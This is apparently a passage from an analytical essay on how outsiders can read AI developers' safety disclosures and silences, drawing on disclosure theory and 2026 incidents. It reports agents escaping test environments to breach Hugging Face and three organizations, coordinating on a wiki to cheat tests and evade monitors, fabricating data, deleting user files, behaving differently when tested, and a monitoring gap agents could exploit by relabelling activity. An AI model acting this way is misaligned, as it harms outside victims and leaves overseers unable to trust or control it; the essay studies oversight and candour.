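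The study shows that large companies chose which Arena results to publish when the website let them, but not that developers do the same in system cards. The Arena also measures what visitors like, which has little to do with safety. Selecting results for a system card would be easier, though, because the developer runs most of the tests itself and no website records the private attempts.

Developers sometimes release a model before its model card, or without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable models). xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August.

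Haste is enough to explain a delay of a few weeks, so these gaps are weak evidence of bad results, though people were using the models in the meantime. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 would make the gap uninformative if the company had decided in advance which models count as frontier. But OpenAI decides which models count, and outsiders can't tell whether it did so before or after seeing the test results.

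### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed on July 16, 2026, that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

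OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. The agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

When OpenAI learned of this depends on which staff are counted. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. Security staff investigated suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it with Hugging Face on July 20. The company went public within a day of making that connection.

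OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The public heard nothing for about eight weeks after late May.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, to examine the breach on its own terms. Nolan reports that the researchers had a few days at the company's offices and that their review covered roughly the week of the breach. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that week. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible.

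OpenAI described the compromise of its own systems in its technical report, including that agents had been able to read 956 stored secrets. The episode was therefore public despite the limits on the outside review, but readers had to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

### Incidents found by looking

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day, it had identified three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations. It notified the organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30.

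The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the three organizations had noticed them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests*. The review covered 141,006 test runs, or about one known incident per 47,000 runs. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, also describes the review as uncovering the incidents.

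Most of the delay between April and July therefore occurred because Anthropic didn't know about the incidents, not because it was concealing them. It had the transcripts all along, but nobody had read them for this purpose, and the company admitted it could have done more to review them. An outsider would have been wrong to take its silence in June as a sign either that it had no incidents or that it was hiding something.

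OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, the activity began in May and included more than 15,000 edits. Two outside researchers came across it in late August while looking for signs of unauthorized agents. Roughly half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI.

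Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had misused a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to the Reuters report, which The Business Times carried as *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the incident.

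OpenAI said it considered the wiki incident similar to others it had already disclosed. This may be sincere, since publishers often omit what they consider repetitive. But if the company withholds incidents because they resemble one it has disclosed, readers will underestimate how common they are.

Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. A company expecting lawsuits might refuse such questions whatever the answer, so the refusal alone was only moderate evidence of another incident.

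The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report about OpenAI's wiki incident, but would not say when. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, regulators knew about the incident before the public did.

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, a model found an access key online and used it without authorization, then invented earnings figures it had failed to retrieve. In another, a model put a file on the public internet so it could cite the file as a source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of May 25, July 9 and August 9, so OpenAI had known about the incidents for 114, 69 or 38 days before disclosing them.

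| Incident | When the developer recognized it | First public report | Time from recognition to the developer's public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face, July 16 | 1 day |
| Claude models break into three organizations, from April | July 24 | Anthropic, July 30 | 6 days |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, from May | Weeks before September 5 | Reuters, early September | Weeks |
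| Six further OpenAI incidents | May 25 to August 9 | OpenAI, September 16 | 38 to 114 days |

Four rows are too few to establish a pattern, and the table can include only incidents that became public. OpenAI was quickest when the victim had already gone public. Anthropic took less than a week to disclose breaches that nobody else had noticed, which counts against the view that developers disclose incidents only when forced to. However, once Anthropic had told the three organizations, it could no longer rely on keeping the matter private. The longest delays were for incidents that had caused little visible harm, perhaps because OpenAI thought they were minor.

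Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### Whether published metrics gave any warning

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Developers publish system cards when they release models, so outsiders had no reason to expect a card for this one.

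OpenAI had records that pointed to the problem. When it reviewed them after the breach, it found that agents' attempts to probe the systems around them and forbidden messages between agents had both become more common during one of the training runs behind this model. But OpenAI had not calculated these rates before the breach, so it had no figures to publish or withhold.

For this review, OpenAI had also improved its monitoring software to catch the kinds of behavior seen in the breach. Some of any apparent rise over rates from the older software could therefore come from better detection, as some of the rise in recorded infant deaths in Soviet Central Asia probably did.

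The hacking test's score could overstate how many exercises the model could solve as intended, even if it counted right answers accurately. Most of the agents involved had already obtained the right answer by cheating, and OpenAI's grading software did not check how they had found it.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these might have been a better warning. They made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board during the breach. An evaluator could have guessed that agents stuck on an impossible task would look for answers elsewhere, although this is much easier to see afterwards.

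Months before Anthropic disclosed the breaches, it announced that its Mythos model was so powerful and potentially dangerous that it would strictly limit the release. From this more direct hint, readers could infer that Anthropic's best models could break into real systems.

The main problem was a mistake about the test setup, not Claude's hacking ability. Anthropic had told Claude that the test was a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that built the test environments. Claude got into the three organizations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. No score for hacking ability could have revealed the mistake. The share of test runs in which a model reached the real internet would have been a useful metric, but Anthropic did not look for such cases until July.

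In at least one case, a developer's published warning pointed to what later happened. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and databases without their consent, and OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) notes that OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. The OECD entry is a machine-written summary, so it is weak evidence of how specific the warning was. Even with a specific warning, users would not have known how likely they were to lose their files unless it included a rate.

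### Bad news that developers published

OpenAI has also published results that it had good reason to hide. Around the time it began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, it said it had found in tests that developers could learn substantially less about misbehavior from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Developers search this reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. The admission deserves extra weight because it is embarrassing to tell customers that a new product is harder to supervise than the old one.

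It is weaker evidence that OpenAI was candid about everything else, because the company was keeping the wiki incident from the public in the weeks before the Reuters story.

The decline also makes other metrics harder to interpret. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that about 2 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's internal summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. The share was much smaller for Astra. That is good news if such instructions are as easy to detect in Astra as in Sol, but outsiders can't be sure they are.

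Suppose monitoring software catches 90 percent of an old model's bad summaries but only 30 percent of a new model's. If 2 percent of the old model's summaries are bad, the developer will report 1.8 percent. If 3 percent of the new model's summaries are bad, the developer will report 0.9 percent. The new model would appear to misbehave half as often as the old one, even though it misbehaved more often.

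Models can also affect which incidents their developers discover. In July, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed OpenAI's accounts of models that had escaped their test environments in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. Most seemed to have escaped to report that they had finished a task, but he pointed out that models might also escape for other reasons without anyone finding out. An agent that announces its escape is much easier to detect than one that doesn't, so the known cases may be unusually harmless.

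OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach contained further admissions, including that training may have reinforced some of the behavior behind it. These are weaker evidence that OpenAI discloses problems voluntarily, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. Before the report was published, Alabama's attorney general had also subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents.

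The six September incidents are better evidence of candor, because outsiders apparently did not know about most of them. But minor admissions can help a publisher seem honest, and Financial Express linked the disclosure to OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. OpenAI cautioned that the six were examples and not a measure of how often its models misbehave. Readers cannot calculate a rate from them without knowing how many incidents OpenAI had to choose from.

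According to The Insider's *OpenAI раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей*, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier reports had been sporadic and too infrequent. It now promises to report an incident within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a closer look. Had the longer limit applied from the day of discovery, the public would have heard about the May incidents in June. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, and complicated cases, especially those involving third parties, go through a slower review, for which the Hugging Face and German wiki incidents would both have qualified.

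## Does the same inference work on developers' safety metrics?

AI developers resemble the sellers in disclosure theory more than most governments do. They need customers, investors and regulators to think well of their models, so a developer with a reassuring result usually gains by publishing it. But the theory supports assuming the worst about a missing result only under certain conditions, and safety metrics meet most of them only partly.

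The inference works only if readers know that a test took place. They know most about tests that a developer's own safety framework promises. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish such a framework and, with each new frontier model, to summarize the results of the risk assessments they conducted under it. For other tests, an outside evaluator sometimes reveals that more information exists. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) mentions that OpenAI had answered a questionnaire and described internal incidents, and that some of what OpenAI shared was not public. Readers learn from this that the company has something to withhold, just as they would from a footnote citing an unpublished table.

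Observers must also be able to check the published numbers. Anyone can buy access to a released model and run an ordinary coding test on it. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new set of coding results because the developers had not reported them. Results on dangerous abilities are harder to check because the model that customers use has safeguards. METR needed a special version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. Nobody outside a company can check its count of internal incidents. The main protection for those numbers is a California law that bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

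Developers risk little by publishing a percentage, but publishing the hacking exercises behind it could help attackers and competitors, and would spoil the test for future models. Bad results also carry legal risks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that courts or authorities may be able to demand internal records, such as incident reports, once a developer has shared them with an evaluator. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a less risky kind of disclosure for safety studies, in which researchers register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen. If developers did the same with test results, readers would at least know where information was missing.

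Readers cannot always tell what a developer wants them to believe. Investors and regulators both welcome a low rate of deception, but a high hacking score impresses investors and alarms regulators. A developer could therefore withhold a hacking score because it was too low to impress investors or high enough to alarm regulators. Suppose weak, middling and alarming scores are equally likely, and a developer publishes every middling score but withholds half of the weak ones and half of the alarming ones. If the score is missing, the chance that it was alarming rises from 33 to 50 percent, but so does the chance that it was weak.

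Finally, a developer can avoid a bad result by not running the test, which is the problem Matthews and Postlewaite found with mandatory disclosure. California's duty to publish applies to assessments under a framework that the developer writes, so a company could avoid a test by narrowing its framework. But it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so readers should probably watch those changes as closely as the scores.

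Even if all these conditions held, a developer could make its silence uninformative by committing to it in advance, as a state can. In an example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), an AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it to an attacker. The system always reveals strength, because that prevents an attack, so the attacker can infer weakness from silence. The defender can end up worse off than if the system had known nothing, unless the system can commit beforehand to staying silent. A developer could commit by announcing, before it trains a model, that it will never publish the model's biological weapons scores, good or bad.

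Models like these simplify a great deal. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sees much scope for using game theory to study AI evaluations, but warns that an abstract model can omit important facts and mislead practitioners who take it at face value. It recommends using such models to examine specific arguments that a system is safe. When a safety metric is missing, an observer following this advice would work out that developer's incentives for that test rather than assume that unraveling applies to the whole industry.

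### The observer's tools

| Tool | For official statistics | For AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Published totals and parts | Almost no totals |
| Long series | Often decades of yearly figures | A few models, with changing tests |
| Independent measurement | Night lights, online prices, trading partners' records | Direct tests of released models |
| Insiders | Archives and former officials, often decades later | Employees, sometimes within weeks |
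| Rivals | Few bodies that compile the same figures | Competitors that run similar tests |

The lack of totals weakens the inference most. Soviet figures for ore, coke and steel had to be consistent with one another, but no equation connects a model's hacking score with how often it deceives its users. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, which may provide one useful total. If the report counted 12 incidents and developers had announced only nine that met the legal definition, outsiders would know that three had not been announced, but not which developers were involved.

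Direct access to released models makes up for much of this. Any researcher can test a commercial model the day it comes out, whereas Western economists could not freely visit Soviet steel plants to weigh their output. But outside researchers cannot test models that a company uses only internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

Employees can report on internal models. An analysis of California's bill, written for the state legislature, describes protection for staff who report false or misleading statements about how a developer manages critical risks. The final law lets certain employees sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A lack of staff complaints is weaker evidence of good conduct where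 complaining is riskier.

Journalists report some of this information to the public, as Reuters did with the German wiki. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models this reporting as a game in which media monitor developers' safety practices and tell users what they find, and users decide whether to adopt the product.

Competing developers can check one another's models. Their disclosures also show what is feasible to publish. If three companies publish a deception rate, a fourth cannot easily claim that doing so is too dangerous. But competitors can share an interest in withholding information, such as evidence of a weakness that affects all of their models.

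### When a metric disappears

Suppose a developer reports how often its models lie to testers for three models in a row, then omits the rate for the fourth. Before noticing the gap, a reader puts the chance of a bad result for the fourth model at 25 percent. She thinks a developer that has a usable result withholds it half the time if it is bad and 5 percent of the time if it is good. The figure might also be missing for a reason unrelated to the result, such as a lack of time or a broken test.

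| Chance of an innocent reason, whatever the result | Likelihood ratio of the gap | Chance that the result was bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 77% |
| 5% | 5.4 | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 45% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 32% |
| 90% | 1.05 | 26% |

Innocent reasons can weaken the inference even when they are fairly uncommon. If the chance of an innocent reason is 20 percent, the result was more likely good than bad. The last column in that row would reach only 58 percent even if the developer hid every bad result.

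The three earlier reports help the reader choose a row. A run of three published figures is about seven times as likely if innocent gaps occur 5 percent of the time as if they occur 50 percent of the time. This comparison assumes that the chance of an innocent gap stays constant, but it rises as a series gets older, because a test that distinguished three weaker models may be too easy for the fourth. An embarrassing figure in one of the earlier reports would also count in the developer's favor.

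OpenAI gave an innocent reason for dropping a prominent metric in February 2026. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and developers had widely used it to show how well their models could code. It measures ability rather than misbehavior, but OpenAI tracks such abilities under its safety framework. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138. Some tests, for example, rejected any solution that did not use a function name the problem never mentioned.

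OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI also probed two competitors' models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and both could recite details of some problems or their solutions. Faulty tests lower scores and memorized answers raise them, so readers could not tell whether a score was too high or too low.

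The 59.4 percent comes from a selected sample, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble solving. That percentage amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full benchmark. If no model could solve those legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 percent. The best reported score was already 80.9 percent, leaving little room to measure further improvement.

This strongly supports the innocent explanation. The test problems are public, so outsiders can check the flaws OpenAI described, and the independent research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI had already begun reporting a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, whereas China waited months before publishing its new youth unemployment rate. Anyone who wants the old score can still run the test on a released model. A reader who accepts all this belongs near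 the bottom row of the table.

But a developer can use real flaws selectively. Suppose every test has serious flaws, and a developer looks for them after 80 percent of its bad results and only 20 percent of its good ones. Every reason it gives for dropping a test would be true, yet a dropped test would have a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise the chance that the result was bad from 25 to 57 percent. OpenAI says that it began to question SWE-bench Verified when progress slowed. The slowdown affected the industry's best scores, so the timing is only weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to hide a result of its own. Developers could mostly remove this suspicion by stating in advance when they would retire a test.

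### True scores that mislead

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a score can depend on a choice that readers may never hear about. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the number of hours a skilled human would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

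Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the evaluator discards those attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was far larger:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
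| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest estimate would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

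METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. A developer that ran the same test could have published only the 11-hour estimate to reassure regulators, or only the 270-hour estimate to impress investors, and either would have been a true result. The Soviet statisticians who picked a life expectancy that rounded to 70 had the same kind of choice, but among figures that were much closer together. METR concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI.

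Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of ordinary tasks but only 1 percent of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2.8 percent. If its successor misbehaves at the same two rates but recognizes 95 percent of tests, they will measure 1.45 percent. The published rate nearly halves, although users see no improvement.

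Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic's own automated tests gave false reassurance about a model called "Hacker-Opus". The tests did not detect severe misalignment (roughly, harmful goals), although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

This makes improvement hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's faults, because the same monitoring would probably catch worse ones. METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. The argument is sound, but an analyst who uses it should avoid treating every result as bad news. METR partly avoids this by explaining that deep access to the company's internal systems could settle the question. For example, evaluators could test versions of a model saved during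 training. If misbehavior rose and then dropped abruptly, they would have a specific reason to suspect that the model had learned to hide it.

### Duties to publish

California's law makes gaps easier to see. A developer may remove trade secrets or security details from its published documents, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. A reader can then judge whether the reason is plausible. The law does not standardize the tests, so a developer can still change them from one model to the next.

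Much of the most relevant information goes only to the state. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and the public has no right to see them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but these include only deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody, so it would probably count only if it involved such deception.

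New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets a new state office write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Both legislatures considered independent audits and dropped them.

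Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's law the first in the country to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each company to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company cannot tie payment to the result. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

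The audit checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. An auditor should notice if the company ran a test it had committed to in the framework and left out the result, but may have no reason to ask about a test that isn't in the framework. Auditors also do not have to repeat the tests, so they can confirm that a company followed its procedure without establishing that the procedure measures anything useful.

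Other governments may go further. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license the organizations that audit developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, and it can demand documents and evaluate models itself. Charnock and colleagues note that the accompanying code of practice also requires companies that sign it to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models. Requirements like these make it harder for a company to avoid a bad result by not testing.

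### Evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues argue for "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators work at a developer's offices with access similar to its staff's. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The system monitored only activity it labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could change one setting to relabel its activity and escape monitoring entirely.

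A published misbehavior rate could not have revealed this flaw. If monitors flag one task in 1,000, the rate is accurate for the tasks they cover but doesn't measure the rest. An outsider would need to know how much activity went unmonitored, and even Anthropic had not known about the gap METR found.

METR and Redwood Research's review at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach had tighter limits. The evaluators worked there for six days and could not query the model involved. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. A broader METR report, which included findings from Anthropic, did not mark each place where supporting context had been removed. Unmarked omissions are worse than blacked-out lines because readers do not know that anything is missing.

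METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar arrangement. METR needed OpenAI's approval for the text, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on nonpublic information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of its conclusions, but also that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust oversight. OpenAI had imposed the same condition on the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the condition is not a sign that it was worried about the newer model in particular.

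In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman both promised to host embedded evaluators. Amodei promised continuing access and proposed that developers not be allowed to redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. One-off reviews can be selective, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may invite evaluators when they expect good news. Continuous access would prevent that, though a company can withdraw a voluntary promise.

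Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings but not of the fact that the assessment took place. They object that the public would then never see the worst findings. That is true, but readers would know that a report existed, so the decision to block it would be unusually informative. Suppose a developer blocks half of unfavorable reports and 2 percent of favorable ones. A blocked report would have a likelihood ratio of 25 and would raise the probability of unfavorable findings from 30 to 91 percent. Readers would still not know what was wrong, so the detailed quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend would be much better.

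### Does scepticism reward candor or punish it?

Developers who expect readers to take silence as a bad sign have a reason to publish, and senders in Jin and colleagues' experiment did respond to what they expected readers to guess. This is a good reason to be sceptical when a developer doesn't report results from standard tests, which are cheap to run and which competitors already report.

Many readers judge a company by the incidents they have heard about. A company that publishes six incidents may get six bad headlines, while one that publishes none gets no headlines. The candid company suffers because readers are not sceptical enough of the silent one. Doubting everything a company publishes also discourages it from publishing, as it does with hostile governments.

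A developer that is candid about safety problems can face legal consequences even if readers don't penalize it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. A company that fears this has a reason to write a narrow safety framework and keep sparse records.

Scepticism can do the most harm when it discourages companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its three break-ins only because it searched its old test runs. If it suffers more for those findings than a company that never searched, other companies have a reason not to search. Readers can reduce this problem by asking how hard each developer looked before comparing incident counts. A report of three incidents in 141,000 runs deserves more credit than a report of no incidents that omits the number of runs examined.
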